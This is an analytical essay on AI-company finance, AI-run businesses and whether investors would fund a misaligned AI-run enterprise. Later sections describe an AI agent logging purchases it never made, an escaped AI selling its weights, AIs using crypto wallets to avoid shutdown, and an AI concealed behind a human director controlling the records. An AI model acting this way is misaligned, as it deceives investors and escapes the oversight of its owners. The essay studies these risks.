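### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Reports of Anthropic's spending commitments differ because they count different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud services, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. In November, Ortutay put the total for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion, with $70 billion due in the following 12 months.

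At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. Its $900 billion in commitments equals more than 13 years of revenue at that rate, and the amount due next year alone is slightly more than a year's revenue. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or raises more money.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can leave at little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, compared with the $441 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend under contracts it can't cancel. This gap is proportionately wider than the one between WeWork's leases and its customers' commitments.

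But Anthropic has a much better business than WeWork, which spent all its revenue on running the buildings it had already opened. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, but only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A new customer therefore normally brings in far more than they cost to serve, although competition could force Anthropic to cut its prices.

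Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 and can invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon is one of four suppliers to which Anthropic has promised a total of at least $390 billion. The $8 billion would cover about 2% of that, so Anthropic will need to find most of the money elsewhere.

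### OpenAI's valuation and commitments

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference. That was a little over half of Anthropic's valuation when it listed eight months later.

Stan reports that OpenAI plans to list its own shares in 2027. Until it files for a listing, it doesn't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders know much less about its sales and costs.

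OpenAI's suppliers depend on its sales. OpenAI accounts for roughly $320 billion of Oracle's contracts, more than twice what OpenAI raised in March, so it will have to pay most of the bill from future revenue or new funding. If its sales disappoint, investors and lenders may be less willing to provide that funding.

### How fragile is the belief?

A single event can change investors' minds about AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

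DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and published the cost in December. The delay fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory that investors may not act on their doubts until a public event leads them to sell together. That event here may have been DeepSeek's app reaching the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend.

The fall in Nvidia's share price did not become self-fulfilling. Customers kept ordering chips, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company to be worth $4 trillion. It was very profitable and didn't need to sell shares to stay in business, so a lower share price did it little harm. A company that relies on investors to pay its bills would have been in much more danger.

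Investors became nervous again in the second half of 2026. DW reported that technology and chip shares fell sharply in August amid doubts that profits would justify the spending on data centres. On the day of Anthropic's listing, US share indexes fell to their lowest level in seven months because of worries about AI. Anthropic's opening valuation was below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had reported in October it might be worth, but one investment manager told Krudy that it was still "too rich for our tastes".

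Official warnings focus on debt and secrecy. In June 2026 the BIS said a sudden change in how investors price risk could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis, and that an AI bust was one possible trigger. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) also reports that the BIS thought companies might be pledging the same asset to several lenders. Circular deals account for "a sizable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue", according to the BIS report quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*.

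The Bank of England raised similar concerns at a meeting in September. Lee reports that the Bank thinks AI companies' growing debts, opaque finances and sometimes circular deals make risks harder to judge and could increase losses if the boom disappoints.

Companies used to pay for most AI investment with their own cash or venture capital, but they now borrow much more. By early September 2026, they had issued about $450 billion of AI-related bonds worldwide that year, more than twice the total for 2025. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026) found that companies were financing a growing share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements. Earlier booms showed that debt can turn a fall in confidence into forced sales and bankruptcies.

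### A race that most companies lose

An AI bust could happen even if investors are right about the technology. *The AI investment race*, a paper published by the BIS, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions and overinvest to get ahead, which leaves the whole industry exposed if revenue is lower than expected. In the model, debt and circular financing make a bust more likely because they help companies commit early, and one company's failure can spread to the others.

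Sensible decisions by individual companies can add up to too much spending. Suppose four equally good companies compete for a $1 trillion market that only one can win. If each spends $190 billion, each has a 25% chance of winning and an expected profit of $60 billion. But three of the four will lose everything they spent, and if they borrowed the money, their lenders will lose too.

Investors in each of the four companies might believe that theirs will dominate, but at most one group can be right. As with the three accounting start-ups, each company's funding partly offsets the advantage that the others hoped to gain from theirs. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic as the leader in AI but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

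### Correct forecast or self-fulfilling expectation?

Much of the rise in Anthropic's valuation looks like a response to its sales. Its last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That was about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. The IPO price in November valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so the valuation rose roughly in line with sales over those months.

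Anthropic has also used surprisingly little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. Most of the money hadn't been spent, so spending it can't have caused the growth in sales. The $10 billion or so that Anthropic did spend may have been essential, particularly if it paid for early models that customers wanted. This would fit the evidence from venture capital that a company's first funding matters most.

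Money can help a company even before it is spent, because a cloud provider is more likely to reserve billions of dollars' worth of capacity for a customer with $131 billion in the bank than for one with $10 billion. A high valuation may therefore have helped Anthropic secure computing power that its rivals also wanted. This is probably the main way investors' confidence has strengthened the company so far, but nobody outside the negotiations knows what terms it would have got with a lower valuation.

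The deals with AMD and Nvidia are clearer examples of expectations changing what companies do. AMD used its shares to attract an order, and Nvidia's guarantee makes it easier to finance a data centre for OpenAI. Both deals can help OpenAI get more computing power than it could easily have paid for alone. If the boom ends badly, some of this computing power may still be useful to others, as in Caballero's model.

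There is much less evidence that money can decide which AI company wins. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, but two months later they valued Anthropic more highly. Anthropic then had a difficult third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to some unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI. Customers seem to respond quickly to model quality, and many can switch easily. More computing power may help a company train better models, but that takes time, and its competitors are buying more too.

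OpenAI may provide a better test over the next few years, because its suppliers and investors have committed money well ahead of its sales. If the new data centres let it build products that win customers it would otherwise have missed, the expectation of success will have helped cause that success. If revenue falls short, investors will have to decide whether to keep paying for the data centres, and Nvidia may have to pay under its guarantee.

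## What AI-run businesses are and how they have been financed

An AI-run enterprise is a business in which an AI system, rather than a human manager, makes most operating and strategic decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers are not AI-run, because human managers run them, even if their staff use AI for much of the work. In 2026 a few small businesses came close to being AI-run, but people or ordinary companies still owned them.

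### Degrees of control

An AI can run a business without owning it. The AI might choose every product in a shop and set every price, while a human owner collects the profits and can switch the AI off at any time.

| Role of the AI | What people do | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: it drafts, forecasts and carries out set tasks | Make the decisions | Common |
| Manager: it makes most daily decisions | Own the business, set its goals and approve large decisions | A few small businesses |
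| Manager with nominal oversight: it makes all the decisions in practice | Sign whatever it proposes | No confirmed case, but hard to detect |
| Independent operator: it controls the money and acts for itself | Cannot overrule it | No known business |

The number of human employees in a business is not a reliable sign of whether a person or an AI controls it. The consulting firm BCG wrote in 2025 that no true AI-only firm, meaning one with no human employees, existed yet. A human owner could still approve every important decision in such a firm, and an AI can be the boss at a shop with human staff.

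Whether oversight is real depends on how the owner uses it. If an AI sends its owner 200 decisions a day for approval and the owner spends ten minutes on them, each decision gets three seconds. An investor would learn more about the oversight from how often the owner rejects a decision, and from whether the business could keep running if the owner switched the AI off.

Some of what an independent AI would need already exists. According to Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case*, many computers run by OpenClaw bots, a type of AI agent, hold the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with a wallet's key can spend the money in it without asking a bank. The article describes a scenario in which AIs use such money to rent computers in many places, so that nobody could turn them off. But an AI on a single computer depends on the computer's owner, who can unplug the machine or move the money.

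### Shops with an AI manager

The start-up Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, a shop in the same city and a café in Stockholm. At the shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles hiring and deals with suppliers.

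*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the café found a barista. The lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says these businesses have no human decision-makers. But Andon employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so it is legally and financially responsible for Luna's decisions.

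Petersson also says he doesn't think humans could run the vending machine much better. Journalists have tested Andon's agents, with mixed results. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In a later test, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and tried to trick it. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff. But it couldn't handle dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference, though the goods arrived just in time.

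An investor would probably worry more about the false records than the late order. Outsiders can't watch a business all day, so they rely on its records to judge how it is doing. An AI manager that records purchases it never made would make those records unreliable, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

Petersson told *Fortune* that simpler businesses suit the agents better, and that the café and the shop are messier than the vending machine because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. He guessed that AI could run something like Walmart in two years and a health-care company in five. His estimates deserve some caution because he has a commercial interest in AI-run businesses.

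These tests provide little evidence about profit, and Andon Market may not need to be profitable. Retail Customer Experience calls it a controlled experiment, and Axios describes it as backed by Anthropic. Its backers seem to be funding it to find out what an AI can do, which they will learn whether or not the shop makes money.

### Skyfall: buying businesses for an AI to run

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, hopes to make money this way. Two of its three founders had sold an AI lab, Maluuba, to Microsoft. In July 2026 Skyfall said it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small software or online retail business and try to double the business's revenue in six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

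By November, Skyfall AI had bought three small online businesses and assigned Steve, a network of AI agents, to run them. Stanciuc (2026) reports early results provided by Skyfall in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*.

| Business | Time under Steve | Result reported by Skyfall |
|---|---|---|
| One | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% |
| Two | Over two months | Revenue 3% below its level at purchase |
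| Three | One week | Too early to judge |

Steve uses a simulation of each business, written in code, to estimate how an action would affect sales and costs. It then compares the forecast with the actual result and adjusts the simulation. In its November press release, Skyfall AI says that before carrying out an action, Steve also checks it against rules, some from the owner and others from past experience. Steve may go ahead with or without telling the owner, ask for approval, or stop, depending on the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers. For example, an owner could let it give refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

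Steve can also change its own code and instructions. During a website update, two agents kept passing the job back and forth, partly because one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall says these changes must stay within limits set by the human owner, who also chooses the goals and makes the most important decisions. Steve is therefore a manager working for an owner, though Skyfall calls it an "AI CEO".

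The growth of 127.7% is hard to interpret. A business that goes from $1,000 a month to $2,277 has grown by that much, and a single large customer could account for the increase. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but had run the business on Steve for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. A new owner might also have spent more on advertising.

The second business's results are just as ambiguous. Skyfall says the business's revenue had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. That could be a real achievement, even though revenue is still below its level at purchase. As with start-ups that raise a lot of money, there is no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. A fair test would compare Skyfall's purchases with similar businesses that human buyers took over at the same time.

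Skyfall's own earlier research gave reason for doubt. In late 2025 it published a simulated theme park in which human players did several times better than the leading AI models of the time. One of its founders told *Forbes* that its AI's success at a similar game, *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, gave the company the confidence to try a real business. The two results are consistent if Skyfall's system did better than ordinary models. AI models have also improved since then.

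Skyfall raised an undisclosed sum from Fidelity, Inovia Capital and other investors, according to its July press release. The company has human founders and 25 researchers, and owns the businesses that Steve runs. Any profits belong to Skyfall, which can replace Steve or sell the businesses if Steve does badly. The investors are mainly betting on the technology, since the businesses are tiny. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more, an average of $400,000 each.

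### Naïve: selling tools for AI-run companies

Naïve, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced in August 2026 that it had raised $28.5 million, over 14 times what Skyfall has set aside for its next five purchases. Nexus Venture Partners led the round, and the start-up programme Y Combinator also took part. Naïve sells the services that an AI agent would need to run a business, but doesn't run businesses itself.

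A coding agent can write an app in an afternoon, but anyone who wants to sell it still has to register a company and set up payments, email and a phone number. With Naïve, the agent lists what the business needs in one file, and Naïve sets up all of it, including the company and its payment cards.

Naïve says this lets agents "operate as distinct legal and economic entities", but the developer keeps control over what they spend and do. By Naïve's own description, every action passes through a checkpoint that enforces budgets, and the developer can require human approval for sensitive actions.

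Naïve's investors can profit as long as many people pay to try running an AI-run company, even if the investors don't know which companies will succeed or whether most will. The lead investor said the product was for "millions of entrepreneurs and small businesses", so it expects the customers to be people.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the closest case to an AI with its own money, began as an art and research project. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set up a website where two copies of the AI model Claude talked to each other endlessly. The two copies came up with a joke religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet, and Ayrey wrote a paper about it with Claude's help. He then trained another model, a version of Meta's Llama, on his conversations with Claude. This model became Truth Terminal, which began posting on the social network X in June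 2024.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed the account and started chatting with it. When he asked what it wanted, it listed a computer processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for improvements, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen called the terms acceptable, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. On 9 July he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted.

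Andreessen got no stake for this money. He called it an unconditional research grant to the account "and its creator" in a statement quoted in DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that he knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of an independent AI.

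In October 2024 an anonymous person created GOAT, a cryptocurrency token named after the joke religion, and tagged Truth Terminal in a post about it. The account endorsed the token. GOAT is a memecoin, a token based on a joke, which people buy mainly because they hope others will pay more for it later.

The price rose sharply after a popular X account posted that Andreessen had sent money to an AI to help it "escape into the wild", and that this had led to a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers thought this meant the AI had created the token itself, and the price doubled by the end of the day. According to the Daily Dot, the same account said the AI was "quickly becoming a millionaire".

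This came true within days. People had sent Truth Terminal about 1.93 million GOAT tokens. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, reports that the price reached $0.52 on 20 October, which made them worth just over $1 million. The price then fell sharply when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It recovered and had reached $0.85 by 25 October, which valued all GOAT tokens at almost $900 million.

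This looks like a self-fulfilling expectation. People bought GOAT partly because of a story about an AI getting rich, and their purchases made the AI's tokens valuable. But the higher price did very little for Truth Terminal. At $0.85 each, its tokens were worth about $1.6 million, or 0.2% of the total, and most of the buyers' money went to the people who sold them tokens. The higher price also didn't give the project a product or customers that could support it once the attention faded. The fall after the spelling mistake suggests that many buyers cared most about whether the AI was real.

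Truth Terminal never controlled the money. Ayrey created its bitcoin wallet and posted that he also managed the wallet holding its tokens, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. He promised not to change its holdings until he had set up a transparent way to decide on changes, and he planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal body. Ayrey later sold Truth Terminal's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, in a private sale, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. He also owned 1.25 million GOAT tokens, which he said were gifts.

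It is less clear how much Ayrey controlled what the account posted. He said it wrote its posts without his intervention, but Lazar reports that he chose which posts it replied to and filtered out racism. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says that he selected among different continuations of the model's text, and that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. So the AI may have influenced the person who held its money, but Ayrey could ignore it, change its code or switch it off.

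### What the law allows

An AI can't sell investors a stake in the business it runs, because it can't own one. According to BCG, no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person in 2025, so an AI couldn't lead a company, sign a binding document or take on a legal duty to act in shareholders' interests. BCG expected that human founders would have to do these things even in a company with no human staff.

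A company, however, is a legal person. It can own property, borrow money and be sued, and it can use software to agree to contracts. If Steve orders advertising for one of Skyfall's businesses, the contract binds the business, not Steve. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human, so an AI can't officially join a board there. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could one day make an advanced AI a legal person, which could then serve as a director or manager.

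The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks an AI can get much of the same power without new laws. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members. The members sign an operating agreement, a contract that sets out how the company makes decisions.

A person could set up an LLC as its only member, write an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever an AI decides, put money into it, and then resign. The LLC would have no members, but it could still own property and sign contracts, and the AI would decide what it did. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, explains that on this argument anyone could give a computer system legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC. Strictly speaking, the legal person would be the LLC, not the AI.

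State laws often dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, so the plan depends on whether the operating agreement can override this rule. In a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) suggests that having members may make little difference. An LLC could have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, so in practice they would never overrule the AI.

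Courts might also refuse to accept such a company. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects critics' arguments that judges would find a way to block it because it is too far from normal legal experience, because they fear that robots will take over, or because the law exists to promote human rights. But even if Bayern has read the statutes correctly, an investor would have to bet on what a judge would do, and there doesn't appear to be a ruling on an LLC of this kind.

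If one state did accept such companies, they could probably operate elsewhere, because American courts usually decide questions about how a company is governed under the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous companies.

Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Utah's law bars state officials from granting AI any form of legal personhood, as *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* explains. These laws may not stop Bayern's plan, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the AI as a person. The state would only have to register an ordinary LLC.

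Another possible route is Wyoming law, which lets a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages shared assets through software on a blockchain, register as an LLC. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the school's law clinic has examined whether an AI could manage such a company or even be a member. The law was designed for groups of people, so it is unclear whether it would allow either.

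Courts could also extend rights to AI by analogy. In the critical report *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects some form of AI personhood to gain political recognition eventually, and notes that its supporters could point to the rights corporations already have.

Even if Bayern is right, an LLC without members would be awkward to invest in. Someone who bought an ordinary stake would become a member, so the company would no longer be memberless. The investor could instead lend it money or buy a non-voting right to some of its profits. If the AI spent the money badly, there would be no owner or board to complain to, and the investor could only sue the company for whatever it had left.

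No investor is known to have financed an AI on these terms. Investors in Skyfall and Naïve backed companies that people control, and buyers of GOAT got a token linked to an AI whose money Ayrey held.

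## Would investors finance an AI-run enterprise they expected to dominate?

An AI with no human owner might still raise money if investors thought it was going to win anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI-run enterprise looks likely to dominate the economy, or a large part of it.
2. People who back it early will do better than people who don't.
3. Each backer is too small to affect whether it wins.
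4. So each of them backs it, and their money together makes it win.

If the AI's aims suit its backers, this is an ordinary investment boom, except that an AI runs the enterprise. But suppose the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with human interests, and that almost everyone, including its backers, would be worse off if it won.

Some backers might not know this. They would see a fast-growing company with human directors and expect it to treat its shareholders as any other company would. Backers who do know need a reason to invest, and the third step gives them one.

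Suppose 100,000 investors can each invest $1 million in an AI-run enterprise. Each investment raises the AI's chance of winning by 0.001 percentage points, so the AI is certain to win if they all invest. Each investor thinks an AI victory would be as bad as losing $50 million. Investing does an investor $500 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for anyone who expects a profit of $250,000. But it also does $500 of expected harm to every other investor, or about $50 million in total. If they all invest, each gains $250,000 but suffers a harm equivalent to losing $50 million, 200 times as much.

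Unlike the ten investors in the earlier funding example, these investors would all be better off if nobody contributed. As in that example, nobody investing is also a stable outcome, so the argument works only if investors already expect each other to invest.

### An escaped AI with something to sell

AI safety researchers have considered the case of an AI that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. In their example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training an AI called Alice. Alice escapes and offers its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a competitor called Beta.

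The researchers assume that a monopoly on Alice's services is worth one to three times the cost of training, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion. They also assume that competition from Beta would halve the industry's profits and that Beta would get 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure is $1 trillion × ½ × 10%. The same calculation at the upper end gives $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion, so the published upper figure seems to leave out the halving.

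Even $750 billion may be too high. Running another copy of a model costs little compared with training it, so two sellers could undercut each other until most of the profit was gone. Beta would also have to worry about Alice selling the weights again to a third company, and about installing an AI that had already escaped from one owner.

But Beta is a customer, not an investor. It can test the model before paying and gets it immediately, so it doesn't need Alice to win or to keep any later promise.

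The researchers also compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They say that if the employee's money grew at twice the fund's rate, it would take 13 years to catch up. The 13-year figure is correct only if the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's. At more ordinary growth rates, catching up by reinvesting profits would take far longer. The table assumes that the fund grows by 5% a year.

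| Growth of the employee's money | Time to match the fund |
|---|---|
| 10% a year, from reinvested profits | 198 years |
| 100% a year | 14 years |
| Tenfold each year, mostly from new clients | 4 years |

If the fund's clients moved half their money to the employee, the two would immediately manage equal amounts. Outside money can therefore close a gap that profits alone would take generations to close, so it matters whether people would hand their money to an AI. A fund manager normally controls clients' money without owning it, and clients can take it back, but a misaligned AI might not let them.

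### Competition without a favourite

In several well-known scenarios, AI-run companies take over the economy with little help from investors. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies. The web begins when businesses adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software gradually replaces managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

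The most automated companies then trade mainly with each other, because they can agree deals faster than people. They sell cheap goods to the public, so few people object. Their human directors can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with their own, it is too late to stop the companies, which eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

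Competition drives every step of the story. Investors hardly appear in it, and no single company has to look like the winner. In one version, automated organisations earn digital currency by arranging deals between businesses. One of these AIs becomes an investor itself, making a fortune on the stock market and buying controlling stakes in major property companies.

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) gives human investors a larger role. In this scenario, people send money to an automated investment fund and hope to get more back a few years later. They choose the fund because it invests well and has no highly paid managers taking a share of the profits. It might invest in companies whose managers and workers are also machines.

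People would still own these companies, perhaps through many layers of other companies. But these owners, whom Alexander calls "the stockholders of last resort", might have little idea what the companies at the end of the chain were doing. Alexander doubts that any of this will happen, because a superintelligent AI would probably emerge before such an economy had time to form.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that investors have good reason to prefer businesses that rely on AI. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of more computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that insist on close human oversight may also become too slow to compete.

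Kulveit and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling expectation in which people who expect AI to take over a kind of work invest less in learning it and more in AI. Suppose students hear that AI will soon do most accounting. Fewer train as accountants, so firms have trouble hiring and buy accounting software instead. The prediction helps bring about the result, even if nobody predicted which software company would win.

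Alexander and Kulveit et al. describe investors, while Critch mainly describes competition. None of them describes people funding a particular AI-run enterprise because its victory seems assured. Unlike the others, that version of the argument depends on the winner rewarding its backers.

### Would the winner pay?

Let p be the chance that the AI wins. Let h be the chance that a backer of a winning AI either gets paid or sells their stake in time. M is the payoff for each dollar invested, and r is the return available elsewhere. If backers get nothing in all other cases, investing is worthwhile when

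p × h × M > 1 + r.

Suppose M is 5 and r is 10%, so a dollar invested has to return more than $1.10 on average. If the AI has an even chance of winning and backers of a winning AI have an even chance of being paid, they can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 5, or $1.25, so investing is worthwhile. If the AI then pulls ahead and its chance of winning rises to 90%, but its greater power cuts backers' chance of being paid to 20%, they can expect only 0.9 × 0.2 × 5, or 90 cents, and investing is no longer worthwhile.

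The table assumes that h falls steadily as p rises, along the straight line through these two examples.

| Chance that the AI wins | Chance of being paid if it wins | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | $0.98 |
| 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| 70% | 35% | $1.23 |
| 80% | 27.5% | $1.10 |
| 90% | 20% | $0.90 |
| 100% | 12.5% | $0.63 |

On these assumptions, backing the AI makes sense when its chance of winning is between about 37% and 80%, because below that range it is too likely to fail and above it, it is too unlikely to pay investors.

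Suppose the AI's backers would receive $5 trillion in total if it won and kept its promises. Investors who required a 10% return would value it at $1.14 trillion in the first example and $0.82 trillion in the second. The valuation would fall by 28% even though the AI's chance of winning had nearly doubled. Raising money would become more expensive as the AI became more likely to win, which would start to reverse the usual loop in which success attracts money and money brings more success.

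Investors' money might arrive too late to matter, because an AI with an 80% chance of winning may already have all the money it needs. Whether they would invest also depends on what they expect the AI to dominate. If it dominates a market but still has to obey courts, shareholders can expect to be paid. They have much more to fear from an enterprise that could ignore the courts.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studied a similar problem in politics. A leader needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains, to defeat rivals, so the leader promises to reward the captains after victory. Once in power, the leader may prefer to keep the money. Captains who foresee this won't fight.

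In Myerson's model, new challengers keep appearing, and the ruler needs captains to defeat them. If the captains meet regularly, they will find out when the ruler has cheated one of them, and all of them can stop fighting. The next challenger then wins. The ruler would rather pay the captains a total of W a year than cheat them if

(R − W)/(δ + λ − λq) ≥ R/(δ + λ).

R is the ruler's yearly income and δ is the rate at which the ruler discounts the future. The number λ is how many challengers arrive in an average year, and q is the ruler's chance of beating one with the captains' help. Rearranging gives the most that the ruler can credibly promise:

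W = R × λq/(δ + λ).

Suppose δ is 5% and q is 50%. If a challenger appears every five years on average, the ruler can credibly promise the captains up to 40% of the income. If one appears every fifty years, the limit is 14%. If no challenger will ever appear, the ruler can't credibly promise anything.

An AI that was certain to dominate forever would be in that last position. The more completely it won, the less reason it would have to pay the people who helped it. Shareholders would also have less power than Myerson's captains. Captains can refuse to fight the next battle, but shareholders can't take back money the AI has already spent.

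Myerson also shows a way to make the promise believable. A leader who deals with each captain separately can recruit only limited support, because the others won't know when one has been cheated. The leader can recruit more by creating a court, where captains can compare their treatment and jointly bring the leader down. Similarly, an AI looking for money might give a group of backers the power to shut down its data centres. But backers would have to believe they would keep this power after the AI won.

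Some people expect much larger payoffs, such as one day exchanging their AI shares for moons and galaxies. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, criticises this idea. It argues that property rights depend on somebody powerful enough to enforce them, and that an AI far more powerful than humans would have no reason to respect their property rights. Even an AI that formally respected them could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Several competing AIs might agree to respect each other's property, but humans wouldn't be part of that agreement.

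A reply to the essay accepts that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, but argues that an AI that follows its developer's rules, including a rule to obey the law, could leave money and ownership much as they are. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which owners of AI shares become extremely rich and stay that way. These disagreements are mostly about AI that does what its developers intended, and h looks close to zero for a misaligned AI that has already won.

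Someone who believes in galaxy-sized payoffs could answer that a tiny h is enough. If M is a million, a 90% chance of victory and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid give an average return of $900 for each dollar. But few people would value having a million times their present wealth a million times as much as what they have now. Investors would also need a reason to think the chance of being paid was one in a thousand rather than one in a billion.

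### Getting paid before the end

As in any speculative bubble, backers can plan to sell their shares before the AI stops honouring its promises, so they don't have to wait for it to win.

If the shares have a 10% chance of becoming worthless each year, the earlier bubble formula implies that, to give investors an average return of 10%, the price has to rise by 22% in each year that this doesn't happen. AI companies' valuations have recently grown much faster than that, so such a rise might not look unusual.

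Early backers can protect their savings by selling their shares, but the AI keeps the money it raised from them, so selling does not undo their investment's effects on the world.

Investors can't always sell their shares. OpenAI warns that it won't recognise sales of its shares that break its transfer restrictions, and that such sales will have no economic value for the buyer. An unlisted AI-run enterprise could impose similar rules, though this would make its shares less attractive. If it listed its shares on an exchange, investors could usually sell within seconds, though perhaps not if everyone tried to sell at once.

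The AI could also reward backers immediately with goods or services. If it gave them 60 cents' worth of software for every dollar invested, the average return in the example with a 90% chance of victory would rise from 90 cents to $1.50. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the AI could keep most of the money. But people with no use for the software wouldn't count it as payment, and those who wanted it could buy it without investing.

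Some investors might accept a poor average return as a kind of insurance. If they expect to lose their jobs when the AI wins, an extra dollar would be worth more to them in that world than it is today. If it were worth twice as much, an average return of 90 cents on the dollar would be worth $1.80 to them. DeMarzo and colleagues made a similar argument about people who invest because they fear being poor when their neighbours are rich. The insurance is useless if the AI never pays its investors.

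Investors' ignorance is probably a bigger danger than any of these motives. Suppose investors wrongly believe that people run the company, and think they have an 80% chance of being paid if it wins. If the company has a 90% chance of winning, they expect to get back $3.60 for each dollar invested, when the true average return is 90 cents. They would compete to invest, and the resulting high valuation would let the company raise more money more cheaply.

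Investors could make this mistake even if the AI were only partly hidden. If it made every decision while a human director signed the documents, investors would see a normal company with unusually good results. The AI might also keep the records they use to judge the business.

Investors might also know that an AI runs the business but misjudge its aims. An AI that needs money has good reason to treat early investors well, whatever it plans to do later. A record of paying them is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them. The payments would be stronger evidence if the AI could have kept the money without being punished.

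### Investors who already give up control

Investors often buy shares that give them almost no say in a company, especially if they expect it to win. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's listing created one special share with 50.1% of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, so public shareholders together can never have more than 49.9%. A separate trust elects most of the board. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no votes.

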